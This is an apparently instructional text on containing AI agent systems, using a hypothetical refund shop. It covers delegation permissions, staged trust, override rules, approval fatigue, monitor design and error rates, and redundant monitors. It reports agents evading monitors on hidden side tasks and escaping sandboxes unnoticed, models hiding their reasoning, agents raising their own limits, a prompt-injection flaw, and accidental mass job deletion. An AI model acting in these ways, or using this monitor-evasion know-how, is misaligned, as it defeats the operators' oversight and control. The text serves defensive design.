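With b = 5 and d = 3, there can be 156 agents, including the orchestrator. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on how often sub-agents call other software and how many resources they use, in addition to the platform-wide cap on the number of agents. The shop could also make sub-agents draw on their parent's budget. An agent with $500 could then give five sub-agents $100 each, and starting more sub-agents would not increase the total budget.

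### The confused deputy

A program can use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy called this the confused deputy problem in a 1988 article. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named the system's billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

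In the refund shop, a chat agent answers customers but isn't permitted to pay them. A customer persuades it that a manager has approved a $90 refund, and it asks worker 7 to send the money. Worker 7 has a valid identity and the amount is under $100, so the gateway approves the payment. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly susceptible to such requests because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a sub-agent that has it.

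One remedy is to narrow authority at each delegation. The software that passes on a task also passes on a record of what the requester may do, and the receiving agent can use only the permissions that the two have in common:

authority for the task = requester's permissions ∩ receiver's permissions ∩ what the task needs

The chat agent may read orders and send messages, while worker 7 may read orders and pay refunds. When worker 7 acts on the chat agent's behalf, it can use only the permissions they share, so it can read orders but not pay refunds. The chat agent can still put the claim in the ordinary queue, where a worker will check it like any other. The platform can apply the same limit to new sub-agents by never giving them more permissions than their parent has.

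The other remedy is to check that authority again at each privileged action, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised for shared computers. Reid and colleagues recommend this especially after handoffs, delays and retries, because a manager may have withdrawn an approval in the meantime. The shop would need about 100 checks a minute, a small load for ordinary software. If the service that stores the permissions fails, the system should refuse refunds.

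Both remedies depend on identifying where a request came from, but a language model mixes instructions from many sources in the same text. In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. Qi and colleagues describe how a specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The assistant had access to data that the email's author couldn't reach. Passing permissions along a delegation chain doesn't help when the gateway receives only a request from the user's own assistant.

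Reid and colleagues describe a stricter design, in which a planning agent writes a script instead of handling the data itself. A separate program runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers to unauthorized destinations. This design works better for tasks the agent can plan in advance than for open-ended conversations. None of these designs would protect the shop from a corrupted policy file, because the workers are supposed to follow that file. The shop also has to restrict who can edit it.

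### Moving an agent through stages

Operators can give an agent more freedom in stages as evidence about it accumulates, but the stages should apply to kinds of action, not to the agent as a whole. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, recommend stricter controls for systems that can do more, and point out that a single tool may allow many actions. For example, a connection to a code repository may let an agent both read and change code. Similarly, a refund worker could be allowed to edit order notes freely but only to propose refunds. The thresholds below are illustrative.

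| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter the stage | What moves it back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read orders and policy | Staff have checked that it can reach only the data it needs | It opens data unrelated to its task: suspend it |
| Propose | Draft refunds for a person to send | Its decisions on past claims match the correct outcomes | It invents an order or a policy rule |
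| Reversible writes | Edit records that keep old versions; place refunds in a 30-minute hold | 3,000 checked proposals without a serious error | A wrong refund leaves the hold unnoticed |
| Irreversible writes with approval | Send money at once after a person agrees | A month of held refunds within the agreed error rate, and a successful test of the approval process | Reviewers miss too many planted errors |
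| Override power | Hold or cancel other agents' actions | Its decisions match those of experienced staff on old and invented cases | It blocks too many valid actions |

The figure of 3,000 proposals comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If a reviewer finds no serious errors in n independent cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 cases, that limit is 0.1%. At the shop's volume, this could still mean 100 wrong refunds a day, worth $4,000. Checking the 3,000 proposals at one minute each takes 50 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 500 hours.

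The estimate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. A good record with honest customers in a quiet week is weak evidence of how the worker will handle fraudsters or the holiday season. The estimate also applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. If the provider replaces the model, the worker should go back to proposing refunds until it passes again.

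A write is reversible if somebody other than the agent can restore the previous state in a known time. Replit's case shows why the agent must not also be able to delete the backup. A delay can make even a payment reversible. If the shop in the earlier example had held each refund for 30 minutes, staff could have cancelled all $40,000 of the payments made in the 10 minutes before the workers stopped. Customers would wait half an hour longer, but that is a smaller burden than reviewing every refund.

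The gateway should move agents down automatically when it detects a clear breach, but a named person should decide whether to move them up. A decoy can give an unusually clear signal of a breach, and Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes decoys that can help detect and stop agents that exceed their scope. For example, the shop could leave a fake payment key somewhere no refund task would take a worker. A worker that tried to use the key would lose its write access at the next gateway call. "Stopping agents and everything they have started" explains how to revoke any credentials the worker already holds.

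Reid and colleagues suggest evaluating an agent somewhat like an apprentice, building up evidence over time instead of relying on one initial assessment. They add that an AI system, unlike an apprentice, can't be held answerable. The person who approves a promotion should therefore remain responsible for it.

### Who may override whom

The shop should give the power to hold payments to an agent that can't make any. A good record alone shouldn't earn a worker override power. If worker 7 could both pay refunds and release payments that a fraud checker had held, the fraud checker would no longer restrain it.

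Blocking an action is usually safer than releasing one. The designer might let the fraud checker hold any refund but let only a person release it. The number of holds also needs a cap, since a faulty fraud checker could hold all 6,000 refunds in an hour. After 200 holds, say, the gateway could call a person, who would decide whether the shop is under attack or the checker has failed. For agents that keep a phone network running, canceling a repair may be more dangerous than allowing it, so the designer has to decide for each action whether blocking or allowing it is safer.

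| Action | Refund worker | Fraud checker | Orchestrator | Authorized person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a worker's refund before the money leaves | Its own only | Yes, up to a cap | Yes, up to a cap | Yes |
| Release a refund that the fraud checker has held | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lower an agent's limit | No | Yes, for refund workers | Yes, for refund workers | Yes |
| Raise any agent's limit | No | No | No | Yes |
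| Change a monitor or its logs | No | No | No | Yes, with a second person |
| Restart agents after a person has stopped them | No | No | No | Yes, with a second person |

Canceling a decision and replacing it are separate permissions. If the orchestrator could change a $40 refund to $90, it would in effect have the power to pay refunds. The rules also need an order of precedence, so that two agents don't keep reversing each other. For instance, a person's stop could outrank a monitor's, and a monitor's could outrank any decision by the orchestrator. If the rules don't settle a conflict, the refund stays on hold.

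No agent should be able to raise its own limits, as the workers in the earlier settings file example could. An agent may treat a limit as one more obstacle to its task, like a missing file. Agents should not be able to raise other agents' limits either, since two agents could then raise each other's. They also should not be able to edit their monitors' instructions, alarm thresholds or logs, because an agent that can do so can make harmful actions look normal without changing any payment limit.

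The access may also be indirect. A coding agent that maintains the gateway can change the $100 limit by editing the gateway's code, even without permission to change settings. Khoo and colleagues count altering agents' permissions as a capability in its own right, so it needs its own controls. For each agent, the designer should trace every file it can write, every agent it can instruct and every program it can install, and check whether it could use any of these to change its own controls. If it could, a person should have to approve changes made by that route.

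### Approval fatigue and the cost of tight limits

Human approval works only as long as people read what they approve. Suppose the shop requires it for refunds above $80, which make up 2% of the total. That is 120 requests an hour, enough to occupy two reviewers. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, each reviewer sees a wrong one about every 17 hours. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so little keeps reviewers alert.

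Reid and colleagues describe how scrutiny declines in these conditions. Reviewers come to trust the system's output too much, tire of repeated requests and start approving them by reflex, and may over time lose the skills to spot an error. The log still shows a human approval for every payment, so the decline can go unnoticed until a serious error gets through.

The shop can measure this by adding known errors to the queue. With one planted error in every 50 requests, a reviewer would see about 10 in an eight-hour shift, and managers could track how many each reviewer catches. The gateway must block any planted refund that a reviewer approves. Reid and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum workload per reviewer and tracking how long each decision takes. When requests exceed the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Under their proposal,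 automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would handle irreversible, unusual or costly ones.

The broader objection is that tight limits remove much of the benefit of using agents. The flat $500 cap, for example, blocks 96% of refunds to guard against a rare fault. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve behavior they can't characterize. Operators often respond by restricting the agent until the system fits a conventional assessment, which leaves mostly procedural work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result.

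Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. The Siren results support this, since Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files about 13 times less often than Mythos 5. But wider access can cancel the gain. If failures become 13 times rarer while each can do 100 times as much damage, the expected loss rises almost eightfold.

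The objection applies most strongly to limits on things the agent does all day, such as reading orders or paying refunds that match a scan, and much less to limits on actions the job never requires. A refund worker can do its job without being able to delete the order database, start 100 copies of itself or edit the fraud checker's instructions. An operator under pressure to loosen controls can relax the limits on routine actions as evidence accumulates and leave the others in place.

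## Building a watchdog that detects harmful behaviour in time

A $40 refund can be wrong even if it breaks no limit, so the shop needs a watchdog to detect such cases. The watchdog's designer chooses what data it receives, how it evaluates that data, whether it checks payments before or after they go through, and what it may do without human approval. A watchdog that raises many false alarms can't safely have much authority, so the designer needs to know its false alarm rate before letting it block payments or stop workers.

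### What the watchdog sees

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Four kinds of evidence are available for the refund shop.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat (a regular signal that a program is running) | Worker 7 has frozen or lost its connection | A worker that runs normally and pays bad claims |
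| Actions | A refund without a parcel scan, or a second refund on one order | The reason for the action |
| Messages between agents | The chat agent tells worker 7 that a manager has approved a claim | Influence through shared files |
| Written reasoning | Worker 7 writes that it will skip the order check to save time | Anything the model does not write down |

Actions are the most dependable evidence because the gateway records them, so a worker can't misreport them. Messages can give warning of a bad instruction before it leads to a payment. However, according to Reid and colleagues, messages could become less useful if agents coordinate through hidden signals or if their communication drifts until people can no longer follow it.

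A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the text in which it works through a task before acting. This text can show why an agent is about to do something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how much it helps a monitor to read an agent's written reasoning. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When the agent was GPT-5, access to the reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests that this may be because it had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, or because monitors already caught Sonnet very often without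 seeing its reasoning. The shop should therefore find out whether its model provider supplies the full text of the reasoning before building a watchdog that relies on it.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

A fixed rule, such as flagging every refund without a parcel scan, takes almost no computing power and gives the same result every time, but it catches only what somebody thought of in advance. A classifier is a statistical model trained on past refunds that staff have labeled right or wrong. It scores each new refund, and the shop sets the score that triggers an alarm. A lower cutoff catches more bad refunds but also flags more good ones.

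A language model can read the customer's message, the policy and the worker's reasoning together. It might detect that the worker has cited a policy rule that doesn't exist, which both of the simpler monitors would miss. But it is slower, costs more and may judge the same case inconsistently.

Suppose each check by a language model costs one cent. Checking every refund would cost $1,000 a day. If 10 refunds a day are harmful, at $40 each, the shop loses only $400 on an ordinary day. It could instead check only the 4% of refunds without a scan, for $40 a day, and a random 1% of the others, for about $10. Without the random checks, the model would never check a fraudulent refund that comes with a valid scan.

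Anthropic economizes in a similar way when it monitors its own staff's use of agents. In its risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes two monitors that run on another of its models, Opus 4.6. One reads only the agent's output, and for the most common agent tools it checks every output that includes extended reasoning. The other also reads the agent's input. It checks a quarter of the exchanges in which those tools take actions, plus everything the first monitor flags.

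Using a much weaker model as the monitor saves money but may not work. When METR's monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the gap in ability between agent and monitor seemed to predict how often the agent got its side task past the monitor. METR measured ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. An operator that upgrades its worker agents should therefore retest the monitor, even if the monitor has not changed.

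### Before the action or after it

A monitor that checks each action before it happens can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. If a check takes five seconds, a shop that processes 100 refunds a minute needs about eight checks running at once, and customers will hardly notice the delay. A coding agent that takes 500 steps to finish a job would spend about 42 minutes waiting if every step were checked. Checking afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but it can only catch a bad refund after the money has been sent.

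The 30-minute hold described earlier gives the shop some of both advantages, since the worker can move on while the monitor examines the refund. A sensible default is to check reversible actions afterwards and irreversible ones beforehand. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI's agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI then required three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests, including real-time monitoring.

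Anthropic relies mainly on checks after the fact for its internal agents. It argues that this gives substantial protection against harms it can reverse, partly because a misbehaving agent would probably misbehave more than once. Suppose an agent has n good opportunities to cause harm and takes each one independently with probability p. It is most likely to act exactly once when p = 1/n. Even then, the probability that it acts either never or at least twice is

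1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

For three opportunities this is 56%, and it rises toward 63% as the number of opportunities grows. An agent that acts twice gives the monitor two chances to detect it, and staff who catch the first attempt may prevent the second.

The argument depends on the monitor having a reasonable chance of catching each attempt. If it catches 80% of attempts and its misses are independent, it will miss both of two attempts only 4% of the time. But a monitor that can't detect a particular kind of fraud will miss it every time. Having several chances to catch an agent also doesn't help when one successful attempt is enough to do lasting damage.

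### The alarm arithmetic

Assume that 10 of the shop's 100,000 daily refunds are harmful and that the monitor catches 80% of them. The share of its alarms that are genuine is

genuine share = H × c / (H × c + (N − H) × f)

where N is the number of refunds, H the number of harmful ones, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate.

| | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
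| Harmful refunds caught | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Genuine share of alarms | 0.8% | 44% |
| Time to review all alarms at one minute each | 17 hours | 18 minutes |

If one refund in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful refunds and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 125 false alarms for every true one. A reviewer who sees one genuine case in every 126 alarms will soon start dismissing them by habit.

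Whether the monitor may act on its own depends on what a false alarm costs. The next table uses assumed costs to the shop: $1 for holding a good refund, $20 in lost business for refusing one, and $150 for stopping a worker for half an hour, which delays 150 refunds at $1 each.

| Automatic response to each alarm | Daily cost of false alarms at 1% | Daily cost of false alarms at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
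| Hold the refund until a person checks it | $1,000 | $10 |
| Refuse the refund | $20,000 | $200 |
| Stop the worker for half an hour | Not feasible | $1,500 |

The eight true alarms save at most $320 a day. With the noisier monitor, even holding the flagged refunds costs more than it saves, and stopping a worker at every alarm would require 500 hours of stoppages a day, when the 20 workers run for only 333 hours in total. That monitor might still be useful for ranking refunds for a person to sample. The more accurate monitor can hold refunds automatically, but it still shouldn't stop a worker over a single alarm. It could also refuse refunds, although a hold is cheaper and lets a person correct a mistake.

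Several alarms together are much stronger evidence than a single one. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a worker that handles 300 refunds an hour sets off a false alarm about once every 33 hours. If false alarms occur independently, a given worker will set off three or more in the same hour about once in 220,000 hours, which for 20 workers is roughly once in two years. The shop can therefore let the monitor stop any worker that sets off three alarms within an hour. If a worker goes wrong and one in 10 of its refunds is harmful, the monitor would raise a true alarm every two and a half minutes on average. It would stop the worker after seven or eight minutes, when the shop would have lost about $150.

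With the 1% monitor, the same rule would stop a healthy worker in more than half of all hours. But that monitor can still detect a fault that affects all the workers. It normally raises about 60 alarms an hour across the shop. If somebody corrupts the policy file and a tenth of all refunds become harmful, it will raise about 530, of which 90% are genuine. The shop could let it stop all the workers when the hourly count passes 200, provided that busy days and new products don't push the count that high. False alarms often come in clusters, so the shop should set thresholds like this from its own records, not from a formula that assumes the alarms are independent.

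The same monitor can be authorised to log a weak signal, hold a refund after a stronger one, and stop a worker or the whole shop when alarms accumulate. Reid and colleagues describe a failure of multi-agent systems in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. A monitor that sends every alarm to the same person can cause this failure by itself.

### How well monitors perform

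The shop can easily count the refunds its monitor flags, but not the harmful ones it misses. With two harmful refunds among roughly 99,000 unflagged ones, a reviewer would have to check tens of thousands to find one. Developers therefore test monitors on artificial cases, and the results depend heavily on how they make those cases.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview contains some of the most detailed published figures. It compares two versions of the monitor that reads both the agent's input and its output. Both versions could see the agent's reasoning, but the early one gave its verdict immediately, while the later one wrote out its own reasoning first.

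| Test | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% caught | 100% caught |
| Attempts at a hidden side task, by agents using extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Linux tasks in which the agent achieved a hidden objective | 70% | 93% |
| Strategies devised by a METR tester with moderate effort | 5 of 10 largely failed to get past the monitor | 7.5 of 10 |
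| That tester's best strategy | About 0% caught | About 0% caught |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

When the monitor reasoned before giving a verdict, detection improved on most of the tests, but the number of flags tripled. At the shop's volume, the later version would raise about 1,000 alarms a day, the same as the noisier monitor in the alarm example. The tester's best strategy shows that an average can hide a complete failure. A monitor that catches 95% of cases may still miss every case of one kind, and an agent that happens on that kind can repeat it.

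Long records also made detection harder. The later monitor caught 87% of one difficult set of cases, but only 32% when the records were about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer. Anthropic notes that this test is less like its real setup, in which the monitor runs many times during a task. A designer should likewise have the monitor check recent actions often instead of reading an agent's whole day at once.

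Anthropic uses a filter to discard 95% of this monitor's flags, and software summarizes the rest so that researchers can pick out the most worrying cases. They read about 50 records a week across both monitors. When Anthropic mixed five test attacks into a day of traffic, the filter and summaries brought four of them to the researchers' attention. If the shop's noisier monitor had a filter that performed equally well, its 1,008 daily alarms would fall to about 50, of which six would be genuine. One person could review that many, but five test attacks are far too few to establish the filter's true miss rate.

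The filter also discarded real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because Anthropic had designed the filter for more serious dangers. A shop that tunes its filter for fraud could miss an alarm about a worker that accidentally refunds the wrong customers.

Coverage also limits performance, because a monitor can't catch harmful actions it never sees. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions it sees, but sees only half of them, catches 45% overall. By August 2026, about half of the text from Anthropic's agent tools reached the fuller monitor at some point, according to the blog rud.is (2026). Anthropic has also acknowledged that its setup has simple ways to disable monitoring, and it withholds the details so that future models do not learn them.

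Both Anthropic and outside reviewers have been cautious about how much such monitoring proves. In its February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called monitoring a weak mitigating factor against an agent that launches a lasting, unmonitored copy of itself, because even one success could have serious consequences. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

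METR reached a similar but sharper judgment on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and no conclusions were changed.

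Test results can also mislead when developers follow a standard method. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (AISI, 2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. With 10 harmful refunds a day, the monitor would miss one every 50 days at the lower rate and more than two a day at the higher rate. The shop should therefore build its test cases from several sources, such as past frauds, staff mistakes and cases invented by people who did not design the monitor. It should report the worst result alongside the average.

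### When the reasoning disappears

A monitor may also become less effective because the agent it watches has changed. AISI's researchers track this in pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected in May.

One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their thinking to solve hard problems. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their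 reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

These tests measure what models can do on request. AISI did not report how often models conceal their reasoning in ordinary use, and a model that can solve a puzzle silently may still write out its plan for a long job. However, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says it did not intend this, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

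If reasoning becomes scarce, monitors will have to rely more on actions, which may not be enough. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure for an unidentified newer model was 32%. 凤凰网 adds that the Mythos 5.2 figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and that AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the least protected one. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions, which suggests that tighter sandboxes also make monitors more effective.

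Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. If they also penalize signs of cheating in the written reasoning, a model can avoid that penalty by no longer mentioning the cheating. A monitor that read only the reasoning would then detect less cheating, even if the model cheated as often as before.

Anthropic has faced the same problem. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report discusses how its training exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that when the company later added a monitor to some of its riskier training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

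The shop doesn't train its own models, but it can measure how much its monitor relies on their reasoning by running the same test cases with the reasoning visible and then hidden. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 30%, the shop should tighten its payment limits before a new model makes the reasoning less useful. It should repeat the test with every model change. It can also require workers to submit a checkable justification with each refund, such as the time of the warehouse scan. The gateway can compare that with the warehouse's own records without relying on the model's reasoning.

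### Who watches the watchdog

Agents and outsiders can attack the monitor, and it can also fail through ordinary faults. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators working inside AI companies test whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue deployment and can be trusted. They note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A smaller operator can ask the same questions about its own monitor and protect it in four ways.

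**A heartbeat that shows the monitor is working.** Every 10 seconds, the monitor could send the gateway the number of the last refund it judged, and the gateway could compare this with the last refund it received. This would reveal a monitor that has stopped reading refunds or is falling behind, which a signal showing only that the program is running would miss. If the monitor slows to 90 refunds a minute while the workers issue 100, it is almost seven minutes behind after an hour. After four and a half hours it is 30 minutes behind, so refunds start to leave the hold before it has checked them.

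The heartbeat doesn't show whether the monitor's verdicts are correct. To check that the monitor is working, the shop could send it an obviously bad refund that the gateway will never pay, and repeat this every 10 minutes. A healthy monitor should catch such an easy case every time, so a single miss is a reason to call someone. The shop needs harder cases to estimate the monitor's catch rate.

**Separate credentials.** The monitor should run under its own account, which can read the gateway's records, hold refunds and trigger the stops it is authorised to use. Like the fraud checker described earlier, it should not be able to issue refunds, so a fault in it can cause delays but not theft. Neither the workers nor any agent that maintains their code should have access to the monitor's account. The people who can change the monitor should use accounts that no agent can access.

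**Logs that agents can't alter.** The gateway should send each log entry to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let the gateway, the workers or the monitor edit or delete old ones. To reveal tampering, each entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the hash before it:

hashₖ = H(entryₖ, hashₖ₋₁)

If somebody changes the amount of the 500th refund, its hash no longer matches and neither do those that follow. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest one to a system that a different person administers. Investigators can also use such logs to examine what the monitor missed. Anthropic's regular monitoring covers only a minority of its sandboxed agent use, but the company keeps records of all its reinforcement-learning runs and most evaluations for such investigations. It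 acknowledges that these records help only if nobody has tampered with them.

The gateway needs a rule to apply as soon as the monitor fails and its heartbeats stop. The table compares three rules for a 30-minute outage, during which the workers would normally pay 3,000 refunds.

| Rule during the outage | Refunds delayed | Cost of delay | Expected loss on an ordinary day | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
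| Hold all refunds | 3,000 | $3,000 | None | None |
| Hold refunds without a parcel scan | 120 | $120 | At most $12 | Wrong refunds on scanned parcels |
| Pay all refunds | 0 | None | $12 | $120,000 |

Paying every refund is the cheapest rule if only ordinary days are counted. But harmful refunds may be more likely when the monitor is down, because a thief has a reason to disable it or wait for it to fail, and the fault that stopped it may also have affected the workers. Holding every refund becomes cheaper than paying every refund once the chance of the worst case exceeds about 2.5%. The middle rule avoids most of both costs, as long as the workers can't write to the warehouse records.

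The rule should also cover recovery. When the monitor restarts, it should check the refunds it missed before the gateway releases any on hold. A person should decide whether to recall payments that went out unchecked. If the outage lasts longer than an hour, the shop could extend the hold to all refunds until someone finds the cause. Someone also has to receive the alarm when the monitor fails. "The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026" describes what happened when OpenAI missed alerts from monitors that were working.

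## Adding redundant and mirrored monitors

A watchdog that catches 80% of harmful refunds misses two out of every 10. A second watchdog might catch those two, or keep the checks running if the first one crashes. It will catch fewer of the missed refunds if both watchdogs make the same mistakes, as monitors built from language models often do.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a mirrored monitor. The gateway sends each refund to two copies of the monitor on separate machines, and a short program compares their verdicts. If both approve, the payment goes ahead. If they differ, the program holds the refund and alerts a person. A difference can reveal a failing machine, a damaged file or an intruder who has changed one copy's instructions, but it doesn't show which copy is wrong.

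Comparing two copies therefore suits systems with a safe state to fall back on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples from transport. In the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the results differed.

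With three copies of the monitor, the program can take a majority vote. If two approve a refund and one objects, the payment goes ahead and the program reports the third copy for inspection. The shop can keep paying refunds even if one copy is faulty. The vote counter has no backup, so it should be a few lines of ordinary software that the designer can test thoroughly.

A standby monitor takes over when the main monitor's heartbeat stops. The workers issue 100 refunds a minute, so about 50 wait if the gateway switches after 30 seconds of silence. The standby needs a record of the last refund the main monitor judged, or some will go unchecked. The main monitor may also have lost its connection without crashing, and could reconnect while the standby is giving orders. A lease prevents this if the main monitor's authority expires before the standby's begins. A standby doesn't help when the main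 monitor runs normally but gives wrong verdicts. If a malformed customer message crashed the main monitor, the same message may crash an identical standby seconds later.

The remaining option is to check the same action with a different kind of monitor. A language model could read the customer's claim while an ordinary program looks up the parcel scan and earlier payments. This can catch errors of judgment that every copy of the language model would make. Because the two monitors examine different evidence, they will disagree more often than copies do, and a disagreement doesn't mean that either has malfunctioned.

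### Why healthy copies disagree

Two healthy copies of an ordinary program usually give identical outputs for the same input, so any difference is suspicious. But language models normally choose their words partly at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the outputs still vary. In its test, 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The outputs vary because the server processes many customers' requests together, and the number it processes at once affects the order in which its chips add numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts then diverge.

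Two copies of a monitor can explain the same decision differently, and both explanations can be acceptable. One copy might approve a refund because "the parcel arrived within 30 days" and the other because "the return meets the policy". A program that compares the texts word for word would raise a false alarm. It should compare only the fields that matter, such as the order number, the amount and the verdict.

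Two working copies of a monitor may still disagree on borderline cases. If the monitor holds refunds that score above 0.80, one copy may score a refund at 0.79 and the other at 0.81. Ignoring small differences in score doesn't help when the gateway must still either hold the refund or release it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that ordinary programs have the same problem, since separately written programs can't guarantee consistent decisions when they compare rounded numbers. The shop should expect some disagreement and measure the usual rate, because a sudden rise from 1% to 5% is better evidence of a broken copy than any single mismatch.

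Operators can also make the outputs repeatable. Thinking Machines changed the arithmetic so that it no longer depended on how many requests the server was handling, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' version. Exact comparison can then detect tampering and faulty hardware, but not errors of judgment, because all the copies make the same ones.

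### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful refunds, and the gateway holds a refund if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss the same refund 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. Now suppose that a share b of each monitor's misses has a common cause, such as a type of fraud that neither recognizes. With a miss rate of p for each monitor,

joint miss rate ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

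If two monitors each have a 20% miss rate and half of those misses have a common cause, the joint miss rate is 10% + 1% = 11%. This is nearly three times the 4% the designer would expect from independent monitors.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

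When half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, a third monitor reduces the joint miss rate only from 11% to 10.1%, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 10%. The shop can estimate this share, b, from test cases. If two monitors each miss 100 of 500 planted frauds and their misses are independent, about 20 frauds will get past both. If 55 get past both, about half of each monitor's misses have a common cause.

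### Separate authors, same mistakes

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. It relied on the assumption that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

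The programs then ran on a million random inputs. Individually, 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared errors came from gaps in the students' understanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be much less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

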